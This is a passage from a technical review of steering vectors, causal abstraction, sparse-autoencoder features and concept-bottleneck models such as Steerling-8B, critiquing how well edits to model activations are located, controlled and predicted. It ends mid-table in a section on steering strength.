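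Some of the other results are less consistent. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 perpendicular directions for each trait, the average difference exceeded the 0.2 threshold in three of the ten combinations of trait and model. In a test with different kinds of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to build the vectors. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores for complicated traits. But more variable scores would normally make Cohen's d smaller, because it divides the difference by the spread of the scores.

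### Two vectors for sentiment

Venkatesh and Kurapath built two vectors for each trait from the same pairs of prompts. One was the difference in means, and the other was the direction of greatest variation, found with principal component analysis. The two vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet Cohen's d between their effects never exceeded about 0.25. The lowest similarity, −0.54, was for sentiment in Llama, where Cohen's d was only 0.19.

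The angle between these two vectors is about 123 degrees, so they are closer to perpendicular than to opposite, though the paper describes them as nearly opposite. It would still be surprising if both raised sentiment equally. Suppose the vectors were equally long and their effects added up. If the first raised sentiment by 1 point, the part of the second that points against it would lower sentiment by 0.54, and the rest of the second would have to raise it by 1.54 to reach the same total.

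Another possible explanation is that neither vector did much, which would also make their effects similar. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shift behaviour as intended, but their table for this comparison has no unsteered score to check this against. The sign of the −0.54 is also uncertain, because principal component analysis finds a line but doesn't determine which direction along it is positive. Someone has to choose, and the opposite choice would have turned −0.54 into 0.54.

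A few more measurements would settle the matter. Steering with either vector should work clearly better than no steering, and subtracting either one should lower the sentiment. If both vectors passed these tests and still pointed 123 degrees apart, the third premise would be very hard to defend for sentiment.

The general conclusion that a trait score can't single out one direction is probably still right. Even vectors made for the same purpose have pointed in different directions, as did Stoehr and colleagues' refitted vectors and the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues built in three ways.

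### Looking for a replacement

A fairer test of the third premise is to forbid any use of v and train a substitute. Jacob and Turner tried this in 2024, in work that Sinii and colleagues cite. They started with a vector at layer 8 of a small Qwen model that made the model write code. They then trained each new vector to reproduce the first vector's effect on the activations at layer 16, while keeping it orthogonal to all the earlier ones. They found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that made the model write code.

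Perpendicular vectors can have a lot in common, so these 800 may not be separate representations of code. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles but have the same first number. If only that number affects whether the model writes code, both vectors work equally well, and for the same reason.

Mutually orthogonal vectors can share a useful direction only to a limited extent, because the squares of their cosine similarities with it add up to at most 1. If 800 such vectors shared the direction equally, each could have a cosine similarity of at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035, with it. Each would then need to be very long to push the activations far enough along that direction.

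The new vectors were much longer than the original, and those that Jacob and Turner shrank to its length stopped producing code. Suitably scaled combinations of several vectors also produced code, as expected if the vectors shared a component. Another possibility is that the layers in between turn quite different inputs into similar activations, particularly since the search rewarded this. Under either explanation, it would be wrong to count each vector as a separate representation.

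Sinii and colleagues got a different result for vectors they trained on mathematics. They first followed a vector's effect through successive layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One layer later, the effect was still almost the same shift for every token, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8 to the average shift. In later layers, the shift became less uniform and was nearly perpendicular to the vectors they had trained separately for those layers.

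The perpendicular vectors might have had the same effect in different ways, as Jacob and Turner's did. To test this, Sinii and colleagues returned to layers 14 and 15, where the original vectors had raised accuracy from 14.3 to 40.0 and 39.2. At each layer, they trained a second vector perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both. Accuracy was lower with the second vector than with the first, and lower still with the third.

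This is some evidence that the original directions are special, since training would have favoured an equally good one. But a second vector that did worse and still recovered most of the gain would count against the third premise as stated. The two experiments also had different objectives. Jacob and Turner copied an existing effect and let the vectors' norms grow as large as necessary, while Sinii and colleagues rewarded correct answers. There may also be more ways to make a model write code than to make it get mathematics right. The number of substitutes a vector has probably depends on the behaviour, so researchers have to test each case.

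### Finding a fact and changing it

The same argument appears in research on parts of a model, such as layers, rather than directions. If editing a layer makes the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the layer seems to store the tower's location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests this inference by comparing where a fact seems to be stored with where an edit can change it.

The comparison used causal tracing to estimate where the model stores a fact. The researchers add noise to the embedding of a sentence's subject, which makes the correct answer unlikely, and then restore the original activations at one place to see how much the answer's probability recovers. In one example, the noise cuts the probability the model gives to "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring the activations at one place makes "Seattle" likely again, that place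 presumably carries information about the fact.

The editing experiments used ROME, which makes a rank-1 change to a feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They covered 652 facts for which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already gave the correct answer. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

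Tracing results did little to predict how well an edit worked. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These correlations are slightly weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME achieved 99% of the largest possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The uniform success matters more, because an edit that works at almost every layer can't show that any particular layer stores the fact.

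To give tracing a better chance, the researchers also tested a version of the task in which the edit had to restore the true answer when the subject was noisy, which is almost what tracing does. Tracing then predicted editing success to some extent, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better. It seems likely that tracing finds where information passes during an ordinary run, while editing finds where a change can override it.

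Wang and Veitch suggest that their probe-chosen attention heads looked special for truthfulness under weak edits because the same activations had determined both which heads to edit and which vectors to add. Heads on which the probes did poorly were therefore also likely to get bad vectors. Chance alone would almost never produce the misleading advantage over random heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$).

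Even with the best edits, the chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might matter for the model's knowledge but not for the text it generates, though they don't consider their evidence rigorous. They recommend judging a location by the best possible edit there. The equivalent test for a steering vector v would compare it with the best vector that training can find without v.

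### A swap that uses the wrong route

Researchers who want better evidence than steering often use subspace swaps. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that even a successful swap can mislead. The model may behave as if a feature had changed because the swap activated a dormant pathway that the model does not normally use for that feature.

For example, suppose a model's activation for an input x is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The output is then x, and it comes entirely from the third number. The first number also tracks x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

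Now a researcher swaps along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0), taking the value from a run with x = 5 and putting it into a run with x = 1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Their difference along the diagonal is (2, 2, 0), so the edited activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The model responds as if x were 5, and the swap would work for any other pair of inputs. Yet the third number, which really carries x, is still 1.

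The trick combines one number that carries information about x with a second that can affect the output. It fails if the researcher removes the part of the direction that has no effect on the output. Only the second number is then left to swap, and it is zero in both runs, so the output doesn't change. Swapping the third number alone still changes the output after the same removal.

Steering by addition can mislead even more easily. Adding (0, 2, 0) to every activation raises the output by 4, although the second number is unrelated to x. In this model, the second premise is therefore false for a steering vector that works.

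*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the charge of illusion. One reasonable defence of subspace methods is that almost any direction divides into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, so finding such a division doesn't by itself discredit the direction. It matters more whether the part that affects later layers varies with the feature on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues argue that a successful subspace swap needs additional evidence before anyone can treat the subspace as the feature, but they don't reject such swaps in general.

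### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

*Causal abstraction* is the theory behind these swaps. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm with named variables and says which part of the network's activations corresponds to each variable. The proposal is correct if changing a variable in the algorithm gives the same answer as changing the corresponding part of the network.

The change to the network is called an *interchange intervention*. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write it as

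$$h_{b \leftarrow s} = \pi h_s + (I - \pi) h_b.$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on a base prompt and a source prompt, and π is the matrix that projects a vector onto the chosen subspace. The formula takes the component inside the subspace from the source and the rest from the base. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of prompt pairs on which the edited network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

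One of their examples shows why this is more informative than steering. The base prompt says that coconuts are brown, asks what colour coconuts are, and lists four colours labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is second, so the right answer is C. The source prompt asks a different question, with options labelled K, B, Q and D, and the right answer is the fourth, D. A researcher thinks that a certain subspace holds the *position* of the right answer.

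If the subspace holds the position, the swap should make the model choose the fourth option in the base prompt, which is A. If it holds the letter, the model should answer D, which isn't on the list. If the subspace is irrelevant, the answer should stay C. A steering vector that made the model say "A" more often wouldn't distinguish position from letter. The swap also uses a value that the model produced on a real prompt, so the researcher has less freedom to force the output with an artificially large push.

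It still can't rule out a dormant pathway, since the diagonal swap in the three-number model would score 100%. A second difficulty is that the definition of causal abstraction allows any map between activations and variables. Researchers nearly always use linear maps, which means they look for directions and flat subspaces.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without the restriction and under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. The map is then flexible enough to create the match itself. Roughly speaking, it could identify which input an activation came from and relabel the activation to suit whatever algorithm the researcher had in mind, so the researcher would learn nothing about the network from finding a match.

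One remedy is to limit how complex the map can be, but Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how much accuracy justifies a given amount of complexity. They conclude that causal abstraction is informative only with an assumption about how models encode information. Muratore and Mathis keep their maps linear partly for this reason.

An interchange experiment can support the claim that a particular direction represents a concept, but only if the model represents such concepts as directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation for a causal variable. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do use a non-linear representation, which researchers compare to the layers of an onion. The lack of known cases in language models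 is encouraging, but researchers have searched almost entirely with linear maps, which are unlikely to reveal exceptions.

### What stronger evidence looks like

An interchange test is more convincing when it includes questions whose answers should stay the same. In Muratore and Mathis's example, replacing a place's continent in the model's activations should change the model's answer about the continent but not its answer about the language spoken there. If both answers changed, the subspace would encode more than the continent.

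The new inputs should also differ in kind from those used to find the direction. In the three-number model, the second number might be nonzero in another kind of text, and the diagonal swap would then give wrong answers. Testing more prompts of the original kind would not reveal this. It also would not reveal that a steering vector depends on an incidental difference between the two batches of text used to compute it.

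Another check is whether the direction tracks the model's mistakes. Most methods train a subspace on the answers the model should give, so the subspace may reflect the task instead of the model. Muratore and Mathis instead use the unedited model's answers. They list the possible answers to a question, measure the probability the model assigns to each, and train the subspace so that swapping it transfers those probabilities. On natural science questions, this subspace followed the model's answers, including the wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers.

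They also trained subspaces to produce a requested answer without copying from a source prompt, which worked for 94.8% of requests on held-out prompts. They treat this control as a separate achievement from locating a variable, and point to earlier findings that the direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction for changing it. Controlling the answer is therefore only indirect evidence of having located the variable, and vice versa.

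Venkatesh and Kurapath instead propose adding structural constraints until fewer vectors qualify. They mention sparsity, statistical independence between the variables, and stability across different kinds of text, but they didn't test any of them. In their small example, a sparsity constraint would select (2, 1, 0) over (2, 1, 5) because (2, 1, 0) has fewer non-zero numbers.

A constraint that leaves only one answer doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Choosing the shortest vector would also select (2, 1, 0), as would choosing the one whose third number is zero, but neither rule is based on anything the model does. A useful constraint needs its own evidence. For instance, a researcher could require that activations vary along the direction when the model reads ordinary formal and informal texts, and that removing this variation makes the model worse at telling them apart. The "To"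 vector would fail such a test for mathematics, and so would the second number in the three-number model, no matter how well they steer.

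## Named concepts as controls: sparse features and concept bottlenecks

A researcher who starts from a behaviour has to work out afterwards what the steering vector represents. Researchers can instead start from a list of named units, find the one for formality, for example, and increase its value. These units can come from a sparse autoencoder trained on a finished model, or from a concept bottleneck, which developers build into the model and train on named concepts. In both cases, the person making the edit sets a single labelled number.

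### The dictionary behind the number

A feature's position in the dictionary and a strength are enough to specify the edit, but the dictionary is large. An SAE with 16,384 features needs about 117 million parameters to encode and decode activation vectors of 3,584 entries, and some dictionaries have millions of features. Any flaws in the dictionary carry over to the edit.

One such flaw is visible in the usual way of applying the edit. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, encode an activation vector h as a list of feature values, raise feature i by s times the largest value in the list, and decode the result. With $d_i$ for the feature's direction and $z_{\max}$ for that largest value, this gives

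$$h' = \hat{h} + s\, z_{\max}\, d_i.$$

The last term is an ordinary steering vector. But $\hat h$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of $h$, so even at strength zero the model continues without whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Adding the last term to $h$ itself avoids this.

### What a feature's label describes

A feature has an encoder row, which determines which texts activate it, and a decoder column, which is added to the residual stream when someone amplifies it. People and language models usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most, since this doesn't require amplifying it. The label therefore describes what activates the feature and may not describe what amplifying it does. The labels for the rank-1 reasoning adapter had the same limitation.

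The two halves are related because a feature that is active on certain texts has to help rebuild the activations for those texts, so the label is decent evidence of what information the feature carries. However, a feature can carry information about a word the model has just read without pushing the model to write that word.

Arad and colleagues describe a feature at layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model that is most active on the word "primary". The logit lens also matches the feature's direction to "primary", so the label seems reliable. They amplified the feature while the model continued the sentence "She saw a". At medium strength, the model wrote about a woman's encounter with a teacher, which they count as no effect. At high strength, it repeated "school" over and over, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text, because "school" is the word that usually follows it.

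A feature at layer 22 steered the model as a user would hope. Its logit-lens tokens were all forms of "hair", although the texts that activated it did not centre on that word. At a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. It repeated "hair" endlessly only when the strength was excessive.

### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues turn this contrast into two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that best match a feature's direction under the logit lens. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20. For the *output score*, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If it has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, they compute

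$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p,$$

and the output score is the increase in P over the unedited model. The "hair" feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. The test takes one run of the model per feature and needs no example texts.

In a sample of 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers had high input scores and output scores close to zero, and features in the last third had the reverse. Few features scored well on both, and amplifying those few tended to produce a word that often accompanies the labelled word instead of the labelled word itself. For instance, amplifying a "contact" feature made the model write about lenses.

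Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled how often the 20 tokens appeared in steered text, while keeping the same number of randomly chosen features made no difference. The test is slightly circular because the score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. AxBench is more independent because a language model judges whether the text contains the concept. The scores below are for Gemma-2 9B.

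| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompt, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues get their two- to threefold improvement by comparing the third row with the first. Selection itself raised the score over their own rerun by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The rest of the gain appeared before any selection, and they suspect it came from different test instructions or an unstable judge.

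Selection also removes the concepts that go with the rejected features, so the average in the third row covers only concepts that the SAE can steer, whereas the averages for the other methods cover all the concepts. A user who wants one particular concept gets no help from selection if that concept's feature fails the test, but the user does learn, with little effort, that the label is a poor guide to the feature's effect.

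A feature can also promote the right tokens but steer the model only at a very high strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discards features that barely change the model's next-token probabilities, then looks for the strength at which each remaining feature steers the model. In a model with 9 billion weights, 2.7% of the features at layer 20 did not steer the model at any strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. The late layers, where Arad and colleagues found most of the features with high output scores, may therefore also be the hardest to steer.

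*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features whose activity correlates most with a behaviour is suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. Part of the reason may be that SAEs often split one concept among several features, so the top-ranked feature captures only part of it. Features close to the direction of a linear probe for the behaviour steered about equally well, which suggests including them too.

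### Breaking a steering vector into features

An SAE can misdescribe the features in an ordinary steering vector, partly because feature values in a standard SAE can't be negative. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for formality, (1, 0), and one for slang, (0, 1). The steering vector (1, −1) adds formality and removes slang, but the closest description available is one unit of formality and no slang, or (1, 0), which omits the removal of slang. The encoder was also trained on whole activation vectors, so its bias terms may not suit a steering vector computed as the difference between two of them.

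A researcher can get around this by encoding the formal and informal texts separately and subtracting one set of average feature values from the other, which gives differences that may be negative. The result describes how the two sets of text differ but does not show what later layers do with the vector.

### Steerling-8B and its named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, developers name the concepts before training the model. Guide Labs built the language model Steerling-8B this way and describes it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, so the evidence for the design comes from the company that built the model.

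A language model first tagged 6.6 million documents in short chunks, and similar tags were then merged into more than 33,000 concepts. A classifier trained on the result labelled a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens. To check the names, people looked at the words most characteristic of a concept and rated how well various names fitted, on a scale from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names suit the word lists, at least in a pilot sample.

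Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. After the last layer, a concept module splits each activation vector h into three parts:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u.$$

The module computes $\hat k$ by giving each named concept an activation between 0 and 1, multiplying it by that concept's learned vector and adding up the results. It computes $\hat u$ in the same way from about 100,000 further concepts that have no names during training. The residual ε is what remains. Because the output matrix is linear, each concept's contribution to a logit can be calculated exactly. If a concept raises the logit of "court" by 3 at an activation of 1, it contributes 1.2 at an activation of 0.4. The module has more than 300 million parameters, about 4% of the model's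 total.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $\bar h = h$. With all three parts present, the output matrix receives the same vector as it would without the module, so the split alone does not force the model to compute through named concepts. An SAE's reconstruction plus its reconstruction error also equals $h$.

Training imposes the constraint. Guide Labs randomly drops out some of ε, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model can't depend on it. One added loss compares the named concepts' activations with the labels. Others train the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones miss without duplicating them. For part of the training, the correct labels replace the model's own concept predictions, which is meant to prevent *leakage*, in which, for example, a "sports" concept also carries information about gender.

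### Whether interpretability grows with scale

Guide Labs claims that with this training, "interpretability scales with capability rather than against it." To test this, they trained smaller models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of compute. They tracked how accurately the models predicted the labels, how separate the named and unnamed parts were, how much of each logit came through the module rather than the residual, and how well the tokens each concept promotes matched its name. All four improved with more compute.

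The drop in ability looks moderate. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B and 60.0 for LLaMA3 8B, and the other models in the comparison were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs describes the drop as a small, fixed offset, but the fitted curves are hard to take at face value. For conventional left-to-right models, they predict a lower eventual loss with the module than without it (1.19 against 1.86), which would mean that the constraint ends up helping. Guide Labs attributes this to the smallest models, in which the module makes up as much as 89% of the parameters. That explanation is reasonable, but it means these experiments can't measure the drop very precisely.

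The third measure also overstates the named concepts' contribution, because it counts the unnamed concepts too. By this measure, the module supplied 87.6% of the logits' total magnitude by the end of the second stage of training. Not every measure improved steadily during the full training run. The match between names and tokens peaked in the first third, and the named and unnamed parts became more entangled in the last third. Further training reduced the entanglement, but instruction tuning then raised it to its highest reported final value.

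None of the four measures tests control. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposed evaluating interpretability methods by intervention. A steering score that rose with computing power would have been evidence from intervention, but Guide Labs does not offer one.

### An attempt to correct medical errors

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, had already tried to use Steerling-8B's concepts to correct its mistakes about medical hazards. They collected 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Physicians judged that 144 of these contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction. The model had to recommend an action, and a program searched its reply for phrases like "call 911" or "urgent care". Steerling-8B flagged 51 of the hazards (35%) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct flagged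 65 (45%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations gave a hazardous case a higher score than a benign one 98.2% of the time.

They then tried to turn the misses into detections. For Steerling-8B, they chose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards and overrode those activations at the bottleneck. For Qwen, they trained an SAE and raised 20 hazard-related features to the level typical of detected hazards, or twice that level. They also added the mean difference between detected and missed hazards to Qwen's activations. They count this as two methods, activation patching and a "truthfulness separator vector", but both use the same formula at different layers.

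| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, 20 chosen concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen, 20 SAE features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, mean difference at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen, mean difference at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

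The concept edits did no better than random ones. The best of the five levels tried was zero, which switches the hazard-related concepts off. Basu and colleagues conclude that knowing what a model represents does not give people a reliable way to correct it.

The Steerling-8B result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Nobody chose the 20 concepts by name. The selection also ignored the sign of the difference in activation between detected and missed hazards, so some concepts may have been more active in the missed cases. There was also little difference to select on, since the chosen concepts' average activation was 0.053 in detected hazards and 0.051 in missed ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a doctor turned up a concept called "drug interaction".

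It is also odd that the model lost half its correct detections when such small activations were set to zero. Chance may explain it. The study specifies greedy decoding only for the mean-difference edits, so Steerling-8B was probably sampling its words. If each reply independently had a 36% chance of flagging the hazard, the model's rate on these 132 cases, rerunning it without any edit would correct about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 detections. Those numbers are close to the figures for random concepts. An unedited rerun would show whether chance explains the result. Steerling-8B may also have had little knowledge to bring out, because it flagged 30% of the benign cases too, and nobody fitted the probe to its activations.

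The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs only on the 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at each token, so its descriptions were hardly sparse. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but the edit may have been far too weak or may not have taken effect. Replacing an activation with an imperfect copy usually changes something, yet here even editing random features changed no output.

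The probe's 98.2% may partly reflect how the researchers assembled the cases. Physicians wrote the descriptions for 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only which collection a case came from would rank a hazardous case above a benign one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. The probe also reached 96% at the first layer, where wording probably matters more than medical reasoning. When Basu and colleagues checked the replies against a broader list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, so much of the model's apparent failure to act arose because the first list missed advice it had given.

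The mean-difference vectors did best, though their only label is the method used to make them. At strength 5, the layer-23 vector added a net 10 detections, while a random direction lost 6. But the researchers built the vectors from the same hazards they tested them on. They also don't report how many benign cases the steered model began to flag, so a vector that made Qwen recommend an ambulance for everyone would get a perfect score in both columns of the table.

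### When a correct name gives control

Guide Labs provides cleaner evidence that a correct name is not enough. Late in the first stage of training, they tried steering Steerling-8B towards 72 random concepts. They added each concept's vector to the activations in a series of layers before the module, instead of overriding the number in the module. A language model then scored the text from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept and for quality.

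| Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompt with the concept's name and description | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Adding the concept's vector | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering introduced the concept more strongly than the prompt did but damaged the text. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any steering strength. A bad label or a direction estimated after the fact cannot explain this, because these concepts were named from the start and the model used their vectors to produce its output. Guide Labs thinks the model failed to respond because its training never included injected vectors.

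Their remedy, the short phases of steering practice described earlier, needed two objectives. One rewards the module for activating the concept whose vector the developers inject. The other rewards the model for giving more probability to words typical of that concept, since an active concept could still promote unrelated filler words. After the second stage of training, which included this practice, the harmonic mean was 1.148. That is still slightly below the prompt's score on the earlier version, and there is no prompt score for the later one.

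A name may also describe only one end of a direction. When Guide Labs subtracted the vector for academic and commercial publishing, words about publishing became less likely, as intended, but words at the opposite end, such as "problem" and "breakpoints", became more likely. They therefore use a different rule for suppression at the output. If the concept's vector would change the logit of token t by $a_t$, then at strength s

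$$\ell_t' = \ell_t - s\,\max(0, a_t).$$

With s = 1, a token that the concept would raise by 2 drops by 2, and a token that it would lower by 2 does not change.

These cases suggest that a correct name gives fairly good control when it describes what the unit writes, the model responds to the edit as it would to the concept itself, and the user wants more of that concept in the text. The "hair" feature meets these conditions. Correcting a medical error is different because the user wants a warning only where there is a hazard. Turning up "drug interaction" for every patient would probably make the model talk about drug interactions whether or not the patient had one. Avoiding that would require a detector to trigger the edit only when needed. A reliable detector could simply alert a clinician, which is one of the uses Basu and colleagues suggest for their probe.

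## Whether the effect of an edit can be predicted

Anyone who turns up a feature labelled "hair" is making a forecast, namely that the next text will mention hair. As the "primary" feature showed, such forecasts can fail. A proper test of predictability asks for such forecasts in writing, before anyone runs the edited model. The forecaster sees the edit and its description, then states:

- what the edit will do to particular inputs that nobody has tried
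- how the effect will change as the strength rises, falls or turns negative
- what else about the output will change

### What an average hides

Suppose an edit raises a score by 2 on seven inputs and lowers it by 2 on three. The mean change is

$$\frac{7 \times 2 - 3 \times 2}{10} = +0.8,$$

so the edit works on average. But no input changes by 0.8, and three move the wrong way. An edit that raised every input by 0.8 would have the same mean and would be much easier to rely on.

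Steering vectors often behave like the less reliable edit. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours with Panickssery and colleagues' method and added them at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. On 500 new multiple-choice questions per behaviour, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. This gap rose on average, but on about a third of the questions it fell. The share of wrong-way questions ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others, and at 50% the direction of the effect on any one question is a coin toss. (A smaller gap doesn't always change the model's answer, so fewer answers would have flipped the wrong way.)

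Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of writing the training texts, varying whether the text ended in an answer, whether it told the model to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five examples, but none was clearly best. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a thesis that covers these experiments in more detail, reports that steering went the wrong way in 29% to 43% of cases, depending on the type of text. More data would probably not have helped either, since for most behaviours a vector built from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one built from 500.

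Vectors derived from different types of text for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but a behaviour that steered well with one type usually steered well with the others. Agreement on single questions was much weaker, and the effects from some types of text were negatively correlated. Which questions go wrong therefore depends on the vector as well as the question, so a forecaster can't assume that a list of bad cases for one vector applies to another.

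### Forecasting failure from geometry

Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer well. One is *directional agreement*, the cosine similarity between each training pair's activation difference and the final steering vector. If two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), their mean is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), their mean is (1, 0) and the similarity is 0.32. Both means point in the same direction, but the second is a poor summary of the differences it averages.

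The other measurement is how well the steering direction separates the two sets of activations. Braun and colleagues project each activation onto the line between the two averages and compute

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the means of the projected values and $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations. With means of 1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give a d′ of 4, and the sets hardly overlap. Standard deviations of 2 give a d′ of 1, and they overlap heavily. Higher values of either measurement went with larger steering effects and fewer wrong-way questions.

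This forecast is useful, and a researcher can make it before steering the model and without knowing what the vector means. But it applies to a behaviour as a whole, so the researcher can predict that a vector will often fail, but not on which questions.

The thesis contains two reasons to be careful about using directional agreement to predict how well a vector will steer. First, adding instructions or examples to the training texts greatly increased agreement, but the resulting vectors steered no better. Agreement may therefore be a good guide only when comparing behaviours with the same type of text. Second, behaviours that steered well also had longer activation differences, and differences that agree cancel less when averaged, so their vectors should have been longer too. At strength 1, a longer vector changes the activations more, which could explain some of the larger effects, though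 it less naturally explains why steering moved fewer answers in the wrong direction. These results come from one model and one steering method, tested on multiple-choice questions.

Researchers have trained steering vectors on a single example and found that some changed the model's behaviour on many unrelated inputs. But success depended heavily on the example, and the best way to tell whether a vector would work was still to try it on a few more prompts.

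### Side effects that the main score misses

Researchers have been slower to measure an edit's side effects. The 2024 forum post *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reported that steering tends to degrade a model's performance, often substantially, and that many papers either don't check for this or underestimate it. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026) reports that specificity, or whether an edit changes only the target property, is still studied much less than efficacy. It tests whether steering preserves unrelated abilities, the refusal of harmful requests, and safe behaviour under adversarial prompts. *SteeringControl* (2025) steers one behaviour, such as hallucination, and measures how others shift. Both papers test for much broader changes than Stoehr and colleagues' KL penalty, which covers only the next token after a task prompt.

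An edit can also improve its target score through an unintended effect. In 2025, Raedler, Li and colleagues, in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, and the aggregate score did not show this difference. For example, if a score adds up the probability an edit removes from all undesirable answers, whether stereotyped or irrelevant, then removing 10 percentage points from stereotyped answers gives the same score as removing 1 from stereotyped answers and 9 from irrelevant ones. Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning squeezes activations into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours become entangled.

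Other work on bias is more encouraging about side effects. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues trained eight vectors for different kinds of social bias on one dataset. Of the four methods they compared, steering had the smallest effect on scores in a general knowledge test. The intended benefit was less predictable, averaging 12.8% on the dataset they had trained on, 8.3% on a second and only 1% on a third.

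Prompting can also have side effects. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and found that the models changed attributes they hadn't been asked to change. Better prompts and reinforcement learning helped to varying degrees but didn't solve the problem.

### What happens as the strength rises

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models that were summarising conversations, news articles and scientific papers, and measured both control and text quality. The table gives average scores for the smallest Llama model on news. A lower readability score means simpler text, and the last column shows the effect of a written instruction without steering.

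| Property | Strength −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Instruction |
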